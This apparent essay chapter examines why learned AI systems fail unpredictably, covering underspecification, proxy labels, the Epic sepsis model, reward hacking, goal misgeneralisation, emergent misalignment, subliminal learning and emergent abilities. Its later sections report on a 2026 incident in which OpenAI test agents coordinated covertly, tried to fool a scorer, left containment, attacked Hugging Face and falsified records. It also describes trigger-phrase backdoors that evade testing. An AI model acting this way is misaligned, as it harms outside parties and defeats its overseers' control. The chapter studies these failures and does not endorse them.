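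prediction = w₁ × declared income + w₂ × taxed income

Suppose that in every past case, the applicant's declared income equalled the income on their tax return, and their income the next year was also the same. Any two weights on these figures that add up to 1 then fit the records perfectly, such as 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or even 3 and −2. But if a new applicant declares $60,000 and has a tax return for $40,000, those three pairs of weights predict $60,000, $50,000 and $100,000.

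The reason is clearer if w₂ is written as 1 − w₁:

prediction = taxed income + w₁ × (declared income − taxed income)

The bracket is zero in every record, so w₁ has no effect on the error. Adding a million more records of the same kind would not help determine its value.

Training still returns one pair of weights, and which pair it returns depends on the starting values. Because the two inputs are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If both weights start at 0, they end at 0.5 each, and the new applicant's prediction is $50,000. If they start at 0.6 and 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2, and the prediction is $56,000. In practice, the computer usually generates random starting values from a number called the *seed*, which nobody chooses for its effect on applicants.

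Statisticians have long known that different models can fit the same data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed how much this matters in practical systems. It calls a training procedure *underspecified* if the procedure could return many models that do about equally well on held-out cases. This is a problem when those models behave differently under other conditions.

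One of their experiments used a simulated epidemic. In the standard equations, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days for which they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

and early data reveal only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Yet with the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, less than 5%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs that fitted the early data identically but gave peaks orders of magnitude apart. They had generated the data from the same equations that they fitted, so they could rule out a wrong model as the cause.

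They then trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary test pictures the copies performed almost equally well, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Distribution shift explains the fall in the average, but not why identically trained copies differed over twenty times as much as before. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

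The researchers found the same pattern in language. They trained BERT, a language model, five times from different seeds, then adapted each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. To measure how much each relied on gender stereotypes, the researchers compared its preference for "he" or "she" in different occupations with the actual share of women in them. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The test scores were therefore almost no help in identifying which model stereotyped least.

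The size of the effect varies. On a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation across the image networks was only about twice its usual size. In a model that classifies skin conditions, much of the variation between skin types could have been chance. Scale helped, but unevenly. A larger image network, trained on far more pictures, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images. On those images, results varied less between its copies than between copies of the smaller network, but on low-contrast images they varied more.

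These experiments are now six years old, and BERT had 340 million parameters, about one three-thousandth as many as Xiaomi's MiMo. They show that the mechanism exists in working systems, but they are weak evidence of how strong it is in the chatbots of 2026. Those chatbots were trained on such varied material that it is hard even to decide what would be new to them. To repeat the experiments at that scale, a company would have to train its largest model many times.

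D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a stress test, which tries a model on cases chosen to probe a particular weakness, is evidence about one trained copy and not about the method that produced it. So a bank that retrains its model every month can't rely on last month's audit, even if the code is the same and the data is much the same.

### When the record measures something else

In the loan example, each past case comes with a *label*, the answer that training treats as correct. Designers often have no record of what they want to know, so they use a related record as a *proxy label*. Nubank used a proxy label that counted a borrower 60 days late as a success.

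In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The health systems wanted to find people with complex medical needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more.

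Spending understates need when a patient can't get all the care she needs. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care in a year. The first gets all of it, but the second has trouble reaching a clinic and gets only $7,000 worth. A model that predicts spending perfectly will rate the second patient as healthier. If she always gets 70% of the care she needs, she would have to need about $14,300 of care to get the same score as the first patient.

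American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because their access to care is unequal. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The effect may have been widespread, since the software reached 70 million US patients a year, according to slides on the study from SCAN Health Plan.

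According to the same slides, the software predicted costs accurately. A test on held-out patients would have confirmed this, because the test labels were also costs. More data of the same kind would have improved the cost predictions without bringing them closer to patients' needs. The next section covers *specification gaming*, in which a system trained by trial and error finds its own ways to exploit a gap between the score and the intention.

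### The Epic sepsis model

Ordinary testing can catch such faults if someone outside the company that built the system does it. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

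*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic's documents gave an AUC (the ranking measure from the Nubank example, on which a coin toss would get 0.5) between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, as Fierce Healthcare reported. This means it missed about 1,700 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and raised false alarms for roughly 6,000 others. It caught 7% of the cases that clinicians had missed, according to MedCity News (2021).

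The causes overlap with those in the other cases. Epic used billing codes as a proxy label for sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called that definition imprecise but allowed that Epic's analysis was not wrong under it. The model also counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, although a doctor who orders them may already suspect an infection. It also did not transfer reliably between hospitals. Outside tests gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

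Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital could train on its own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the new training target as a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on about 227,000 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

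Even so, when the researchers set the alarm to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Catching 60% required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed many more patients with Emory's setting. The results also leave out some of the earliest cases, up to 30% of all sepsis patients at one site, because the model gives no usable score in the first hour without a blood count. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

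### Known types and unknown instances

An engineer could fairly object that these failures are all of familiar types, each with a remedy. Hospitals can test a model on their own patients before using it. Developers can train several copies and compare them on stress tests, or use outside knowledge to exclude implausible ones, as epidemiologists do when they take the length of an infection from medical studies. Health systems can train models to predict illness instead of spending. Companies can watch for changes in the data and retrain, and Nubank's network still performed well on later data. The second sepsis model shows that these methods work, and anyone who counts only failures will overestimate how often learned systems fail.

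The remedies make failures rarer, but they don't let anyone list the remaining ones in advance. Before 2018, a hospital's planners could have listed "the model may do worse on our patients" as a risk, but they would have had to run the test to learn how much worse, and for whom. People who expected proxy problems in general still had to think of comparing risk scores with measures of illness, separately for Black and white patients, to find the one that mattered.

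Passing one stress test also doesn't show that a system will pass the next. D'Amour and colleagues took 100 versions of BERT, adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them with misspellings, negations and other traps. A version's score on one trap was usually a poor predictor of its score on another, unless both tests probed the same weakness. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) write in *Algorithmic Robustness* that operators can find it "extremely difficult to forecast" which changes will harm a system, and that performance can collapse with little warning. Their paper is a short guide for researchers and policymakers and reports no measurements of its own, but the BERT results are consistent with its claims.

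Monitoring also detects errors only as fast as the true outcomes arrive. Nubank waits six months for its labels. Zillow learned what a home was worth when the home sold, and by then the company had bought more. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory likewise finds out too late. Monitoring works best when errors do little damage and show up quickly, and it protects least against a rare, very damaging error.

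### Whether more data would settle it

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that even a very large record of data would not solve all these problems for complex social systems. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises the working paper in which he makes this argument. He builds on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1964 that in a complex enough system nobody can work out why events happened or what will happen next. The parts of such a system influence one another, and a person's life depends on several such systems at once.

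Sunstein's main evidence is a contest in which 160 research teams used years of detailed data on families with unmarried parents to predict how those families would fare. He describes the results as only slightly better than chance. The organisers instead compared the entries with a simple four-input formula, which the best entries only narrowly beat. By either comparison, detailed data and modern methods added little. But the contest covered a few thousand families, so it can't show that predictions from a much larger record would also fail. Sunstein concedes that a machine that knew "everything about everything" might succeed, but he claims that nobody can collect that much data. He also accepts that AI may sometimes give good ranges of probability, and may forecast better than people do.

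Fagan argues that some of the data can never exist. An algorithm that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend can learn only from prisoners whom judges released. If judges jailed every tall defendant, no record could show what tall defendants do when free. The bank has the same problem with Ben. It turned him down because of the learned formula, so it will never find out whether he would have repaid. The more strictly the bank follows the formula, the less it learns about the people it rejects.

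People also react to predictions and to the policies built on them. In Fagan's example, a state builds a dam to protect 2,000 families from floods, and 200 more move in because the area is now safer. Home sellers reacted similarly when they accepted the Zillow offers that were too generous. Finally, people invent things, and no record of the past contains inventions that haven't been made yet. Fagan agrees that models will keep updating, but argues that an update can begin only after the errors have appeared.

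His argument is less convincing when he appeals to quantum physics to show that truly spontaneous action exists, since uncertainty about particles doesn't help a bank judge its borrowers. He also shows only that perfect prediction is impossible, which is less than his argument needs, because a bank can make money and a hospital can save lives with predictions that are merely better than the ones they had. How much the limits on prediction matter depends on how fast the area changes and how serious the errors are.

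The limits of a machine's predictions do not by themselves put a person back in charge. Fagan argues that if machines cannot keep up with a changing world, people will remain central wherever there is novelty, and fears of technology taking over the law are exaggerated. That would follow if people always noticed when a model faced unfamiliar conditions and took the decision back. But he also warns that tools that work in static areas produce errors when someone transfers them to changing ones, and the original sepsis model stayed in use at more than 100 organisations long after outsiders had published its faults.

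## Behaviour that nobody asked for or trained for

The systems in the last section failed by making bad predictions. Epic's model, for example, could miss a case of sepsis, but its only output was a risk score. A system that takes actions can fail in more ways, because it may take kinds of action that its designers never considered.

### How a search finds whatever scores well

One of the best-known examples involved no neural network. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings up and down at a steady rate. They used a board of transistors joined by switches that a computer could open and close. The computer tried many patterns of switches, measured each circuit's output, kept the patterns that scored best, altered them slightly and tried again. Some of the high-scoring circuits were picking up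 and amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial, rather than oscillating themselves. The signal was steady enough to score well during the brief measurement.

The circuit produced the oscillating output that Bird and Layzell had asked for, and its score did not depend on where the oscillation came from. A simulated circuit could not have picked up radio waves unless the programmer had thought to include them in the simulation.

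*Specification gaming*, usually called reward hacking in reinforcement learning, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon where targets kept reappearing. It repeatedly crashed and caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

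Training by trial and error on a large scale makes such discoveries likely. Suppose a trick turns up by luck in one attempt out of 10,000. The chance that it turns up at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

which is about 92% for the 25,000 attempts in a single step of Xiaomi's training. The model then gets a strong push towards it. If the trick is the only success in its group of 16, it counts 1 − 1/16, or about +0.94, compared with +0.75 for each success in the earlier example where four attempts passed.

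Training tasks that nobody can solve honestly are particularly dangerous. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but if one attempt passes by cheating, the model can learn only cheating from that group.

OpenAI has set such tasks by accident. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI says one agent had to change the time shown on a post on a practice social media site, but the site's interface didn't allow this. The agent took full control of the machine it was working on and changed the time that way. Another agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original and copied it. Both agents earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

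OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. It also says that engineers often want an agent to find hidden shortcuts, so they have trouble deciding which ones to allow in training. AlphaGo's move 37 came from the same sort of search as the boat's circles in the lagoon, and people admired the move because it did what they wanted.

### The agent that ran past the coin

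A score that measures the right thing does not guarantee the right behaviour either. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game with automatically generated levels. The player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points, which is the only way to score. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

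For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles competently on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In new conditions, the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

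Their formal definition has two parts. The agent's reward in the test must be low, and on average

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

where τ is the path the agent takes, p_agt is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, and p_dev is its probability if the agent is following an arbitrary routine. An agent that runs into a wall for an hour would fail the second part. The researchers checked the definition by calculating both probabilities in a simple grid world.

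The training score could not have revealed the problem, because "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same 10 points on every training level, just as declared and taxed income were equal in every record in the earlier bank example. Comparing several trained copies, a remedy from the last section, would not have helped much. Copies trained with different random seeds consistently learned the same wrong goal, apparently because going right was easier to learn.

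Other games gave similar results. In one maze, the agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers offered it a red line and a yellow gem instead, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although surplus keys were worth nothing.

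In CoinRun, goal misgeneralisation fell greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. A version of the maze needed much more variety before the agent stopped relying on location. In each case, though, somebody first had to think of moving the target. Working out what to vary is easy in a game with one coin but much harder for office tasks, where many things are true of every training task and nobody has noticed most of them.

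### From insecure code to harmful advice

Someone who knows to look for "go right" can see it in the training levels. Researchers found a much less obvious connection between training and behaviour in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved well. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each of their 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no violence, politics or advice about life.

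The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with almost none from the original GPT-4o. The harmful answers included claims that AI should enslave people and dangerous suggestions for a user who said they were bored. Another model graded the answers. The researchers had selected the eight questions, and the rate was about 6% on a broader set that they had fixed in advance.

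Their control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- A model fine-tuned on secure code for the same kind of request did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough.
- A model fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with users who said they needed it for a class on computer security, did not become misaligned either. The flaws themselves were therefore not enough.
- A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests complied more often, but gave far fewer harmful answers to the open-ended questions.

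In a further experiment, the training examples showed the assistant writing insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The resulting model gave harmful answers when the phrase was present and behaved almost normally without it. A tester who did not know the phrase would have judged the model safe.

*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Before publishing, the researchers who studied it asked outside researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the actual results were rated highly surprising. Collecting these ratings before publication makes them useful evidence for premise 2, because anyone can claim afterwards to have expected a result. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey since updated, reports that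 the rate of this behaviour rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a more capable model.

Other groups have found the effect with different models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's publicly released model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal calculations to favour honesty cut the rate only to 20–25%.

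Researchers can partly explain this behaviour. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as the model works, and researchers can compare the average list behind harmful answers with the average behind harmless ones. They can add the difference, called a direction, to the model's numbers or remove it. According to the same survey, adding one such direction to a well-behaved model made as many as half of its answers misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model restored good behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026) cites work suggesting that fine-tuning produces the broad change because it is easier to learn than "write insecure code but otherwise behave well". If that is right, the cause resembles the one in CoinRun, where training also produced the simpler of two rules that fitted the examples.

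*Knowingly Wrong* suggests that training a model to give answers that contradict what it otherwise treats as true may also trigger this behaviour. It describes work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who tried several ways to fix the problem, including mixing harmless examples into the training data and fine-tuning the model on harmless data afterwards. The models then passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training.

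Most of these experiments deliberately trained a model on bad examples, which a careful company would avoid. But training can also produce bad examples by accident when a model exploits loopholes in its tasks, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic trained a model on tasks with known loopholes and rewarded it for using them, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers.

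Developers have known to test for emergent misalignment since 2025, so it is no longer unforeseen. They still cannot reliably predict which narrow training sets will cause it.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Reading the training data and removing anything objectionable does not always prevent such surprises. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. In one test, where the animal was the owl, the share of answers in which the student named it as its favourite rose from 12% to over 60%. The researchers called this *subliminal learning*. They also passed on misalignment this way, after removing numbers with unpleasant associations.

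The effect usually disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that it depends on shared starting parameters. A toy model with two parameters, u and v, shows how this could happen. Both parameters start at 0, the model's number output is u + v, and its preference for cats is u. Raising the teacher's u to 1 gives it a preference for cats and also changes its number output from 0 to 1. The student starts with both parameters at 0 and trains only to match the teacher's number output. Each step raises u and v equally, so both end at 0.5. The student now produces the right number and has acquired half of the teacher's preference for cats, though its training data never mentioned cats. If the student had computed its number output from other parameters, training would not have changed u.

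Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the student and teacher start from the same parameters, a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, cannot move the student's parameters away from the teacher's.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. The study covers only models with published parameters, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. It therefore did not test OpenAI's models, which are among those in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably. Cloud and colleagues had also produced the effect without LoRA, in a small network that recognises handwritten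 digits. So LoRA may explain why the effect is strong in some language models, but it can't be the only cause. Companies that train new models on text written by their older ones have a reason to find out whether the effect occurs in their own training.

### Whether new abilities appear without warning

Those experiments concern what a system tends to do, but researchers also disagree about whether they can predict what a larger system will be *able* to do. Wei and colleagues (2022), as quoted in *Emergence* (2025), called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size, and larger ones did much better. If abilities appear this way, researchers can't predict them by testing small models.

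Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is

p¹⁰

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model has improved steadily, but someone who sees only the scores will think it suddenly learned the task. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they switched to metrics that give partial credit, many of the jumps smoothed out.

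*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a test of 19 models on problems that take several steps to solve. Scores were near zero for models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations and rose sharply above that. The researchers fitted a trend to the weaker models, and it accurately predicted how the best five would do at every step except the last, which in one set of problems was a simple division. Since division is not a new ability for a large model, they suggested that small errors in the earlier steps had been adding up.

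Their result favours Schaeffer and colleagues, but the jump still matters even if scores that give partial credit rise smoothly. A payment to an account number with nine correct digits out of ten still goes to the wrong account. For someone who depends on the whole answer, the system goes from useless to useful over a short range of sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a way to predict this change by measuring accuracy on the parts of an answer and using it to calculate accuracy on the whole.

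Even this may fail when a company can afford only one training run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models many times with different random seeds, and retrained parts of larger ones. With the same data and settings, an ability grew steadily with size for some seeds and jumped for others. The authors argue that the *probability* of learning a skill rises smoothly. Suppose it is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. A company that trains one model of each size will see the skill appear abruptly at one of them, and which one depends partly on luck. Partial credit would not smooth out that jump, because each run either learns the skill or doesn't.

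By 2026 few researchers defend either extreme. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether abilities appear suddenly depends on the task and on how a model's training unfolds. It also reports a proposal by Du and colleagues to define emergence by how well a model predicts text instead of by its size. This would make models of different sizes easier to compare, but it wouldn't show where the next threshold lies.

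Average scores are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) pointed out that average performance across the 202 BIG-Bench tasks tended to improve with scale, while performance on individual tasks improved gradually, improved abruptly, stayed level or got worse. Developers also have to choose a task before they can plot how scores on it change with scale, so better metrics can lead to decent forecasts for the tasks they choose but can't help with an ability that nobody thought to test.

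### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must retrieve a hidden string of data using only that weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

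OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined the attack, most of which took place between 11 and 13 July. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, already on the market.

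The trouble began with tasks that had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken in the intended way, which was unplanned. OpenAI has a lower count of 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model has solved. But those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

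OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reached a similar view from about 17,600 recorded actions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had never set up that check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the answer.

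METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. METR could also see the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. But there was too much material for its investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They found that the model made errors and described other agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified passages in about 7% of the records, apparently as small tests.

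Many agents noted that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. Some risked ruining their own task to get information for the others. A few refused on ethical grounds, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

### Known cheating and poor containment

The computer scientist Cal Newport attributed the incident to OpenAI's sloppiness. He saw no rogue agent or surprising new ability in it, since ExploitGym tests hacking. An expert quoted by Live Science likewise advised readers to separate the technical evidence from the marketing, because AI companies benefit when their models look powerful.

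OpenAI's own timeline supports much of this. Agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in May, and by the end of that month some had reached the internet without permission, which an OpenAI team noticed. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The managers handling incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

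Nor was the cheating new. METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that it could not confidently measure the model's abilities, as Fortune (2026) reported. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors pointed to the scoring, according to Financiarul. An agent that admitted failure and an agent caught cheating got the same mark. Suppose that mark is 0, a pass is 1, and a cheat escapes detection with probability c. Cheating is then worth c on average and honesty 0, so cheating pays whenever there is any chance of success. If detection costs k points, cheating pays only when

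c > k ÷ (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 points, an agent would need a better than 75% chance of escaping detection to gain from cheating. A test normally only measures a model, so ExploitGym's marks can't have taught these agents to cheat, but training tasks marked in the same way could have. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that cheating had increased during the runs that produced the research model.

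The August reports, which came out after Newport wrote, do not fit the picture of a system doing what its designers built it to do. The instructions limited each agent to one weakness in one piece of software. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that this habit spread to channels it had never provided. Nobody planned for hundreds of supposedly isolated agents to organise themselves, or for an attack on an outside company over a check that did not exist. OpenAI called it "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the cause was models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

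On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, and that it had made 27 of them public. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

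Both sides can be right, because they describe the event at different levels of detail. By July, OpenAI had strong reason to expect that agents with impossible tasks would cheat and that some would get out of the test environment. It did not need to foresee the message board's organisation, the target or the imaginary scorer to disconnect the test from the internet, just as the workers in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* did not need to foresee an explosion to guard their lamps. The break-in is a "foreseen unforeseen" in the strict sense, and the case for blaming OpenAI rests on the part that was foreseeable.

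Better containment has reduced the problem but not ended it. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. But on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, another agent allegedly escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's monitoring caught it within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before a person stepped in.

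## What "too complex to understand" means, and what can be proved about it

OpenAI had every parameter of the models that broke into Hugging Face and long records of what they did, but it still disagreed with METR about why they did it. Full access to a system does not guarantee that anyone understands it. People who call AI "too complex to understand" may mean any of four things:

- Nobody could read the whole system.
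- Nobody can explain why it gave a particular output.
- Nobody can predict its outputs.
- Nobody can verify that it has a certain property, such as never giving a certain kind of answer.

Premise 3 in the argument about oversight, that people can't fully understand a learned system or predict what it will do, conflates several of these four claims. Each can be true when the other three are false.

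A table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers up to 100,000 would have ten billion entries. Nobody could read the whole table, but anyone who can multiply can predict and explain any entry, and a short program can check them all. People also know how a pair of dice works and can be certain that the total will be between 2 and 12, but they can't predict the next throw.

Some small neural networks for steering drones away from other aircraft have about 13,000 weights each, few enough to print on several dozen pages. Engineers can run a network to see what it will advise in a given situation, and they have proved some properties of these networks, but they can't say what most of the weights contribute.

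Verification can also fail when understanding and prediction succeed. Mathematicians have believed since the 18th century that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but nobody has proved it. A programmer can write ten lines of code that test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first number that isn't such a sum. Anyone can follow each step. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so people can safely predict that the program will still be running tomorrow, but nobody can prove that it will run forever.

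A large language model is too big for a person to read. Reading Xiaomi's larger MiMo model at one parameter per second would take about 32,000 years. Whether people can explain, predict or verify what such a model does depends on what they want to know. Engineers can guarantee that a chatbot's answer won't exceed a set length, because ordinary code cuts it off, but not that the answer will be true.

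### Explaining one decision

The bank's learned formula turned Ben down, and he can get a complete explanation. The formula started at 0.70, subtracted 0.21 for his debts, and added 0.01 for his year in the job and 0.20 for his credit score, for a total of 0.70. He needed more than 0.75. He would have got the loan with a credit score above 625, or with debts below about 27% of his income.

An analyst could try to do the same for a Nubank customer by changing one transaction and running the network again. But the effect of that change may depend on every other transaction in the history, so the analyst can't infer the combined effect of two changes from their separate effects. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that this opacity keeps AI out of some uses, such as mortgage assessments where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Nubank, however,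 does use its network in credit decisions.

### Why nobody can test every input

Testers can try every input to a small system. If the bank's formula takes debt in whole percentages from 0 to 100, job tenure in whole years from 0 to 50 and credit scores from 300 to 850, there are 101 × 51 × 551 possible combinations, or about 2.8 million. A laptop can try them all in seconds.

A chatbot accepts text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs of exactly 20 tokens, about the length of this sentence, is

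50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

At a trillion inputs a second, testing them all would take about 3 × 10⁷⁴ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ inputs. Testing those at a slower rate of a million a second would take three million years. Someone would also have to judge the answers, and real prompts are often thousands of tokens long.

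Developers therefore test a sample of inputs. A sample that resembles real use gives a good estimate of how often common failures occur. But a sample is very unlikely to reveal a failure that depends on one particular phrase, like the phrase that triggered harmful answers in the fine-tuned models in the last section.

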